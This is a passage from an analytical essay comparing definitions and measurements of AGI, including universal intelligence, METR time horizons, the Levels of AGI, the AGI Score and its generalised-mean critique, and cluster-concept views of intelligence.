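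No one can calculate the number exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not see this as a flaw in the definition, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularities, even though nobody can check for every regularity. They suggested estimating the number by running an agent in many randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

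### Why simple environments count most

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. If asked on an IQ test what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone would say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that a test should, on average, reward agents for choosing the simplest explanation, which it will do if simple environments count for more.

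*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit. An agent that doesn't know what environment it is in may do well to prefer simple explanations, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is what people care about. Running a hospital matters to people, for example, but takes far more bits to describe than the coin game.

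According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. The paper proposes other ways of comparing agents, but they are even harder to compute.

### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the computer it runs on. Any general-purpose computer can run a translator for another's programs, so switching computers adds at most the length of the translator, which hardly matters for many purposes. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses the length as an exponent, so a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

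Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while B earns 0.6 in both. If the environments' shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long on one machine, A scores 0.119 and B scores 0.094. On a machine where the lengths are reversed, B still scores 0.094 but A drops to 0.053.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how much this can lower the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They changed the measure so that nearly all the weight fell on one environment, where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI's score then drops almost to 0, while agents that start with a different action score almost 1.

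Leike and Hutter also showed that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will come arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy and never rewards it again if it deviates. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If one did, the choice of reference machine would not affect how the two ranked. But whenever two agents would act differently, someone could write an environment that leads up to that moment and then rewards only one of them. One agent can dominate another on a shorter list of abilities, but only because the list leaves out environments like these.

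### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings of agents could change with the reference machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents that can deal with many environments. The order of their own simple examples was also not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

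Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their theorems establish the worst case, but provide little evidence of how often switching between two sensible machines would change the ranking of two real systems. Someone could accept every theorem and still expect GPT-6 Astra to score higher than GPT-3 on any machine that a reasonable person would choose.

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to find out by comparing how easily machines can simulate each other, hoping to identify the simplest ones. Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out, this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

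The requirement might not exclude much. Leike and Hutter built a machine that makes AIXI stick to a given policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, this machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Running its programs on the original machine takes more extra bits, but still few if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

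The formula turns any capability profile into one number, but someone still has to choose the weights. Picking a reference machine sets them, just as picking benchmarks does, but its effect is harder to see.

### How long would it take a person?

Human working time is a more down-to-earth unit. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. AGI is then a matter of degree:

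| Time for the experts | Some tasks the system must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | look up facts, answer questions about a short passage |
| 1 hour | diagnose patients, write short articles, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | negotiate business deals, develop an app |
| 1 month | found a startup, write an operating system |
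| 1 year | basically everything |

Ngo expected time to matter because even people find it hard to stay coherent over long projects, and a language model drifts further from anything in its training data the longer it works. Long tasks also take more computing power and real time to train on. In 2023 he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs.

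One reader objected that measuring a task by how long it takes a person leaves out the person's preparation. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could answer many questions about string theory in a second because he had built up intuitions over years. The reader also pointed out that two tasks that take a person equally long can be very different for an AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but the reader expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought language models would never manage the design.

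Ngo replied that the time spent learning is itself a task. He counted a month of original research as a month-long task, and thought it unfair to test an AI only on the questions that one expert happens to have studied. But he conceded that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, and expected only that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. This means that evidence can count against the one-scale view.

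Some evidence counts against a single scale based on task length. Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes. Months after that date, the best model still failed most of AutomationBench's office tasks, some of which probably take a careful clerk about ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to judge whether two books fit on a shelf, which takes a person a second or so, after models had learned to do much longer jobs. Neither failure refutes a claim to be a *t*-AGI, because the definition requires success only on "most" tasks. But somebody still has to decide which tasks to count, and that is a way of weighting them.

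### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, turned a similar idea into a measurement. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since it is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

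METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It usually runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Such a curve can be written as

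*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The results have been very regular. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too low.

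Human time is an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the analysis treated the human times. The horizons themselves changed more. For example, counting people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%.

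Tasks that take people the same amount of time also vary a lot in difficulty for one model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for AI, GPT-5 would have had a success rate near 50% on most of those tasks.

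### Horizons outside software

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours on software, a horizon 100 times shorter would be about 7 minutes, and one 1,000 times shorter would be about 43 seconds. The single number people quote is the horizon for software. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it stressed the importance of defining which tasks the measure should cover.

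Models seem to have much shorter time horizons on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured the horizons directly. But METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

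By 2026 the best models were also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) judged its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

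METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for both kinds of work would hide this difference, which METR had added the new tasks to find.

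### What has to be true

If abilities rise together, models will rank in the same order under any reasonable weights, even if their abilities are jagged by human standards. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours in software and 7 minutes in another field, and each new version doubles both. Every version would be extremely uneven compared with a person, but better than the last in both fields. METR found similar trends in different domains, which is consistent with abilities rising together. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 do not fit this pattern, since the first is better at mathematics and the second at office work.

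If abilities don't rise together, a single scale requires weights that people with different aims would all have reason to accept. The weights could be based on simplicity, human working time or, as OpenAI's definition of AGI suggests, economic value. But a company choosing an assistant and a government worried about cyberattacks could rank the same models differently without either making a mistake. A defender of the view could give each its own scale, which would be useful to both, but a system might then count as AGI on one scale and not on the other.

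## The view that AGI is a threshold every ability must reach

People who want different things from AI will disagree about weights, but a definition of AGI can do without them. It can require a system to reach a set level on every relevant ability. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the system's scores and *c* is the cut-off, the system is an AGI when

min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *c*

Under this definition, a system qualifies if its weakest score reaches the cut-off, however far its best scores rise above the rest, so jaggedness does not make the definition vaguer. If the cut-off is 50 and the three example systems have profiles A (90, 20), B (60, 60) and C (95, 30), only B qualifies, although C has the highest average.

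People who hold this view look at the weakest ability because a lot of real work uses several abilities together. An assistant that forgets every past conversation cannot manage a month-long project, however well it writes code. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose worst component limits its power.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", which classify systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Above "No AI", there are five levels of performance:

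| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, at chess |
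| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, at predicting the shapes of proteins |

"Skilled" means that the system is compared with people who have the skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must match the median person who is literate and fluent in English, which is harder than matching the median adult worldwide.

A general system reaches its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Robotic abilities make it more general but aren't required. The Levels paper treats learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality. In September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT as level 1, "Emerging AGI". ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple programs, but not at most other tasks.

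The scheme originally required a system to reach a given level on most tasks, not all, though it sounds like a minimum for every task. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They did not settle on a percentage or a list of tasks. They also wrote that a tester can show a system is *not* an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This test conflicts with the "most tasks" requirement when a system passes 95% of the tasks but fails a few that almost any adult could do.

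The share of tasks on which a system must reach a level can make a large difference to its rating. Suppose a system is Expert at 60 tasks out of 100, Competent at 35 and Emerging at the last 5. It is an Expert AGI if the required share is half, a Competent AGI if it is 90%, and only an Emerging AGI if it is 100%.

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original levels, describe a level of AGI as "a floor of capability above which spikes rise" and AGI as a floor "across all skills". Taken literally, this definition is stricter than the 2023 rule and would put the system in the example at Emerging. It also separates how weak a system's worst abilities are from how strong its best ones are, which a single level used to combine.

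They recommend tracking both. A complex attack, such as breaking into a protected network, needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so such attacks become more feasible as the weakest of these abilities improves, even if no single ability stands out.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

A threshold for every ability is clear only if the list of abilities is clear. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by another Google DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten "cognitive faculties" drawn from research on human minds. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

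They propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same private tests, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. For each of the ten faculties, the tester calculates the percentage of these people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

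On this view, a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and a lag in even one would show that it cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues say that the second kind of system matches at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately but not for all ten together, because someone who is weaker than the system at nine faculties may be far better at the tenth. If people's abilities in the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only about one person in a thousand on all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times). People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would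 be larger, but it could still be well below half.

The framework is a plan for measurement, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also said that an AGI must be consistent. Whether a model reaches the threshold can therefore depend on how its attempts are scored. With a cut-off of 90%, the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* would pass on their single-try scores, but on average they would fail under the stricter rule that requires success on all sixteen tries.

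Burnell and colleagues treat such variation between attempts as a source of uncertainty that testers should report with each score. But for someone relying on the system, an ability that comes and goes is a weak one. Morris and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 against Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the language models of the day were already AGI. They replied that a model that can do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

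### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and scored real systems. In their definition, an AGI has mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed from tests of people, and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
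|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0% | 0% |
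| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing new memories. People work out the Score by hand from descriptions of the tasks, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

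Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models on their project page, so the 57% describes a leading model of 2025, not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models would probably score higher on some abilities. Astra's 98.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for example, suggests that on-the-spot reasoning has improved, although that ability could add only three more points.

The total score is an average, but no ability can add more than 10% to it, so a system that proves new theorems gets no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did. AGI is defined as a total of 100%, which requires full marks in all ten abilities. The definition is therefore a threshold for every ability, which fits the view that the weakest component limits the whole engine. Strengths can make up for weaknesses only in totals below 100%.

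People quote those lower totals as measures of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They advise publishing the whole profile along with the total.

### Capability contortions

An AI system's weaknesses are easy to miss when it can use its strengths to work around them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and their main example is memory. A model without long-term storage can still have a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers load the window with an entire codebase or a record of earlier work, so the model uses working memory in place of long-term memory. This is inefficient and takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

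Search tools can hide another weakness. Language models often invent facts when recalling what they learned in training, so developers let them look things up. This makes their answers more accurate, but the models still have no growing store of their own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who mistake these workarounds for broad ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

An obvious objection is that people also use notebooks and search engines. One principle behind the Levels of AGI is to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a workaround that did everything a memory does would count as memory. Burnell and colleagues likewise want to test how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and to include its built-in tools. But they caution that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge,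 the test measures its searching and not its memory.

Whether a model with a good notes file deserves a zero for memory storage depends partly on the tester's rules and partly on whether the workaround holds up over time, which testers can check. Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how it can fail, since the agents kept every rule they wrote and greatly slowed their own work. Burnell and colleagues count forgetting, the ability to discard outdated or irrelevant information, as part of memory, so by their standard the agents managed information badly even though they stored it well.

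### Averages that hide holes

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average itself. A high total can hide a complete absence of some essential ability, because an average has high compensability. He proposes the generalised mean, a family of averages in which a single number, *p*, sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

*M*ₚ = [ (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p* ]^(1/*p*)

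When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

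The three example systems show the effect:

| *p* | Kind of average | A (90, 20) | B (60, 60) | C (95, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 55 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 42.4 | 60 | 53.4 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 32.7 | 60 | 45.6 |
| minus infinity | lowest score | 20 | 60 | 30 |

B stays at 60 because its scores are equal. C starts ahead of B but falls behind as the rule becomes stricter, even though both abilities have the same weight throughout. The choice of *p* is therefore separate from the choice of weights, and it can also change the ranking.

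Fourati applies this to the AGI Score. He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%. To avoid relying on one value of *p*, he averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 an integrated score of 24%. The same averaging lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%.

He adds that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark's makers made it, and an easier set of puzzles could have produced scores just as close to 58%.

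### What the zero does

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean, which is based on multiplying the scores together, should be exactly 0%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces any zero with a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶, to keep a single zero from making the whole mean zero.

Anyone can check the effect from the published table. Written as fractions, GPT-5's other nine scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.0073. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product multiplied by whatever stands in for the zero:

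| Number used in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0% (no replacement) | 0% |
| 0.000001% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |

Fourati's formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where his constant would mean 0.000001% and give about 10%. His 16% appears only if the constant is a fraction of 1, which makes it 0.0001%. (The table has 15% there because the current scores add up to 57%, not 58%.)

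He describes the constant as a minimal detectable level of competence. But people graded the memory tests by hand and recorded the results in whole points, so the grading could hardly distinguish 0% from 1%. Values in that range could put GPT-5's geometric mean anywhere from 0% to 39%, so the figure of 16% depends more on the choice of constant than on the model itself.

The integrated score is less fragile, though the constant affects it too. With a true zero, values of *p* at or below 0 contribute nothing, and GPT-5 still scores about 22%. A constant of 1% raises this to about 36%.

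Fourati's general point still holds after these corrections, since GPT-5 has a gap that doesn't show up in its average. But strict averages can also exaggerate gaps. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within single abilities, which lowers GPT-4's general knowledge score from 80% to 6%. GPT-4 scored zero for culture but got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, so few people would say it knows only 6% of what an educated adult knows.

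The geometric mean can also make progress look odd. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage and the same on everything else. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. Most of the rise in the geometric mean would come from the first percentage point in memory storage.

How much a high score on one ability should make up for a low score on another depends on how real tasks combine abilities. Suppose each score is the chance of success at a task that needs only that ability, and that all ten kinds of task are equally common. Then the ordinary average is the share of tasks the system completes, and a system without memory fails the tenth of tasks that need it. If every task needed all ten abilities, the chance of success would be closer to the product of the scores, and GPT-5 would complete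 no tasks because it has a score of zero.

Real work falls between these extremes, since different tasks need different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, while advanced mathematics takes mathematical knowledge and reasoning. Translating a letter may need no long-term storage, whereas supervising a new employee needs a lot. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance. Until they do, neither the average nor the strict versions can be treated as a measure of how much a system can do.

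### Choosing the abilities and the cut-off

A definition that requires every ability to reach a threshold doesn't need to weight the abilities, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. Adding an ability can lower a system's lowest score but never raise it, so a longer list makes AGI harder to reach, even if every ability on it is reasonable to include.

The two lists of ten differ in what they include. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, on which GPT-5 scored only 3 points out of 10. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They list social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several abilities. A slow system with strong social skills might therefore pass Burnell and colleagues' list but fail the other.

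Both lists also need rules for combining the tests within an ability, where averages can again hide very low scores. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing despite scoring zero on rhythm and on judging music. That may be enough if the minimum applies only to whole abilities. If it applies to every item within them, a system with no sense of rhythm cannot be an AGI, and many well-educated adults would also fail the standard.

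A total below 100% also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Moving a mouse pointer quickly counts for 1% of the AGI Score, as much as planning does. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. If memory storage were left out, the total would rise to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

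*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines who makes these choices. Psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model before anyone argued about whether AI systems were AGI, so nobody designed its list of abilities to pass or fail a particular system. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had discretion over how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. The people who define the Levels of AGI work for the company that builds the systems. Aguilera Briones argues that a public standard needs outside checks on who certifies a result and who may change the rules, but does not take the company's role as evidence of bias.

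Tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably also has a good working memory for other things. But a model might repeat the list perfectly because the digits are still in its context window, and its score might predict little about its other abilities. Aguilera Briones points out that the long record of such tests with people cannot settle the question.

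Where to set the cut-off is also a choice. The three schemes compare AI with skilled adults, adults who finished secondary school, and a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that full marks on their test would require mastery of all ten areas, which is more than a college degree requires.

People who favour a threshold can reply that these choices matter only for systems near the boundary, which have no obvious gaps left, only doubtful ones. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and both lists include memory, so it fails on either list at any cut-off above zero, whatever the weights.

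### Systems that change the world from below the floor

A system could fail one requirement and still transform society. For example, a model might design new medicines and write most of the world's software but have no lasting memory of its own. It would not be an AGI on the threshold view, though a pharmacist or a programmer might see that as a pointless technicality.

Morris and colleagues concede in their paper on jaggedness that such systems could transform society long before their floor reaches AGI. But they think a system with very poor memory or planning would probably have little impact, however good it was at mathematics. They leave open whether a system with a floor at the Competent level and the right peaks could have effects that people had expected only from higher levels.

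Some might object that the bar is too high, and that once a system can handle most of an educated adult's job, demanding human-like memory unfairly changes the standard. Aguilera Briones takes this objection seriously but says it is a reason to choose another definition, such as OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work. It doesn't show that the system matches an adult in every ability.

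Hendrycks and colleagues answer this more directly by giving the other milestones their own names. They define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research by itself, and "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Some of these might arrive before AGI and others after it. They define AGI by breadth comparable to a person's, not as the point at which AI becomes dangerous or profitable.

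That answer fits how AI companies already manage the most serious risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for extra precautions when a model gains a particular dangerous capability, not when it becomes generally intelligent. The report warns that such capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. If a government waited for a system to pass all ten tests before preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, it could easily be too late.

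## The view that AGI is a region with vague edges

Requiring every ability to meet a standard excludes people as well as machines. Most adults, for example, would fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose testing.

People who hold the third view think a system can be an AGI even if some of its abilities are weak, provided it is good enough at enough things. They don't expect anyone to find the exact point where "enough" begins.

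### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known recent defence of this view. It is a commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist. It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

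The words "a human" can mean one ordinary person or anyone at all. On the second reading, the system has to match the best number theorist at number theory and the best novelist at fiction. The blog post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* points out that this standard requires genius, though it sounds modest, because many things Einstein could do are beyond nearly everyone else. Chen and colleagues reject the second reading because humans are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so a definition that almost no human satisfies must define something else.

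They conclude that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth. Breadth is ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance within those domains. Clear cases show roughly how much is enough. For example, a person has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator does not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. Between such cases, they write, "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

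Johnson, writing for the University of California, says that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own fields. It doesn't need to be universal either, since no individual can do every cognitive task and no person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus does. Johnson adds that the system doesn't need to work the way a human brain does, or to surpass people, which would make it a superintelligence.

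We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge AI in the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Had the best models reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | basic literacy, adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
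| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific discoveries | not required, since few people ever make one |

For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The third tier looks less remote now that an internal OpenAI model has produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

The argument works against definitions of AGI that require every ability. It is weaker as a case that current models have enough abilities to qualify, because most gaps in a person's abilities are of a different kind. A physicist who knows no law could learn some, but a model that stores no new memories can't make up for that by studying. Pointing out that humans have gaps too therefore isn't enough to show that a gap like this is tolerable.

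### Concepts without a definition

Many useful words have no exact definition. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess has an opponent and a winner, but patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball at a wall has no opponent and nothing to win. Games may have no feature that they all share, only features that overlap from one game to the next, as noses and chins do in a family. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance. Philosophers have since applied the idea to art, to virtues and to mental categories such as intelligence, according to *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026).

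Family resemblance explains how people can use a word without a definition, but it doesn't help much with very unfamiliar cases. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog thread, imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. It is unclear whether this is a game, because the aliens do it for fun but it involves no choices or strategy. The commenter thinks it would be better to invent new categories than to argue about the old one, and that AI raises the same problem for "intelligence".

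The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a stronger idea, the homeostatic property cluster. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes it as a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. The standard example is a biological species. Tigers resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed. Some animals, such as hybrids, are borderline, and an unusual tiger may lack a typical feature, but "tiger" is still much more than a convenient label. A cluster of this kind has vague edges, but scientists can study the mechanism that keeps its properties together.

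Reynolds thinks general intelligence is such a cluster. In a person, brain development, memory consolidation and control over attention help keep the abilities together. When stress weakens someone's working memory, for example, they can lean on what they already know. If a system does well on a test but loses its abilities after a break or without its tools, Reynolds would say it has a capability profile but not general intelligence.

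He therefore wants to measure stability as well as ability. Testers would check whether a model's profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the model remembers what it learned in earlier sessions, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. He also makes testable predictions. For example, suppose two models reason equally well today but only one retains what it learns. After 72 hours, with no access to the earlier conversation, the model without retention should do worse on new multi-step problems. If it doesn't, Reynolds accepts that his account is wrong about how memory and reasoning are connected.

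He also proposes replacing the equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score with weights that reflect how central each ability is to human intelligence. His illustrative figures give 14% to reasoning, 13% to mathematics and 7% to storing memories. Applying these weights to GPT-5's published scores raises its total from 57% to about 64%. The increase is awkward because Reynolds says that a system unable to store anything lacks something essential, and GPT-5 scored zero for storage. The higher total obscures this gap, which his stability tests would detect.

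### Heaps and tall people

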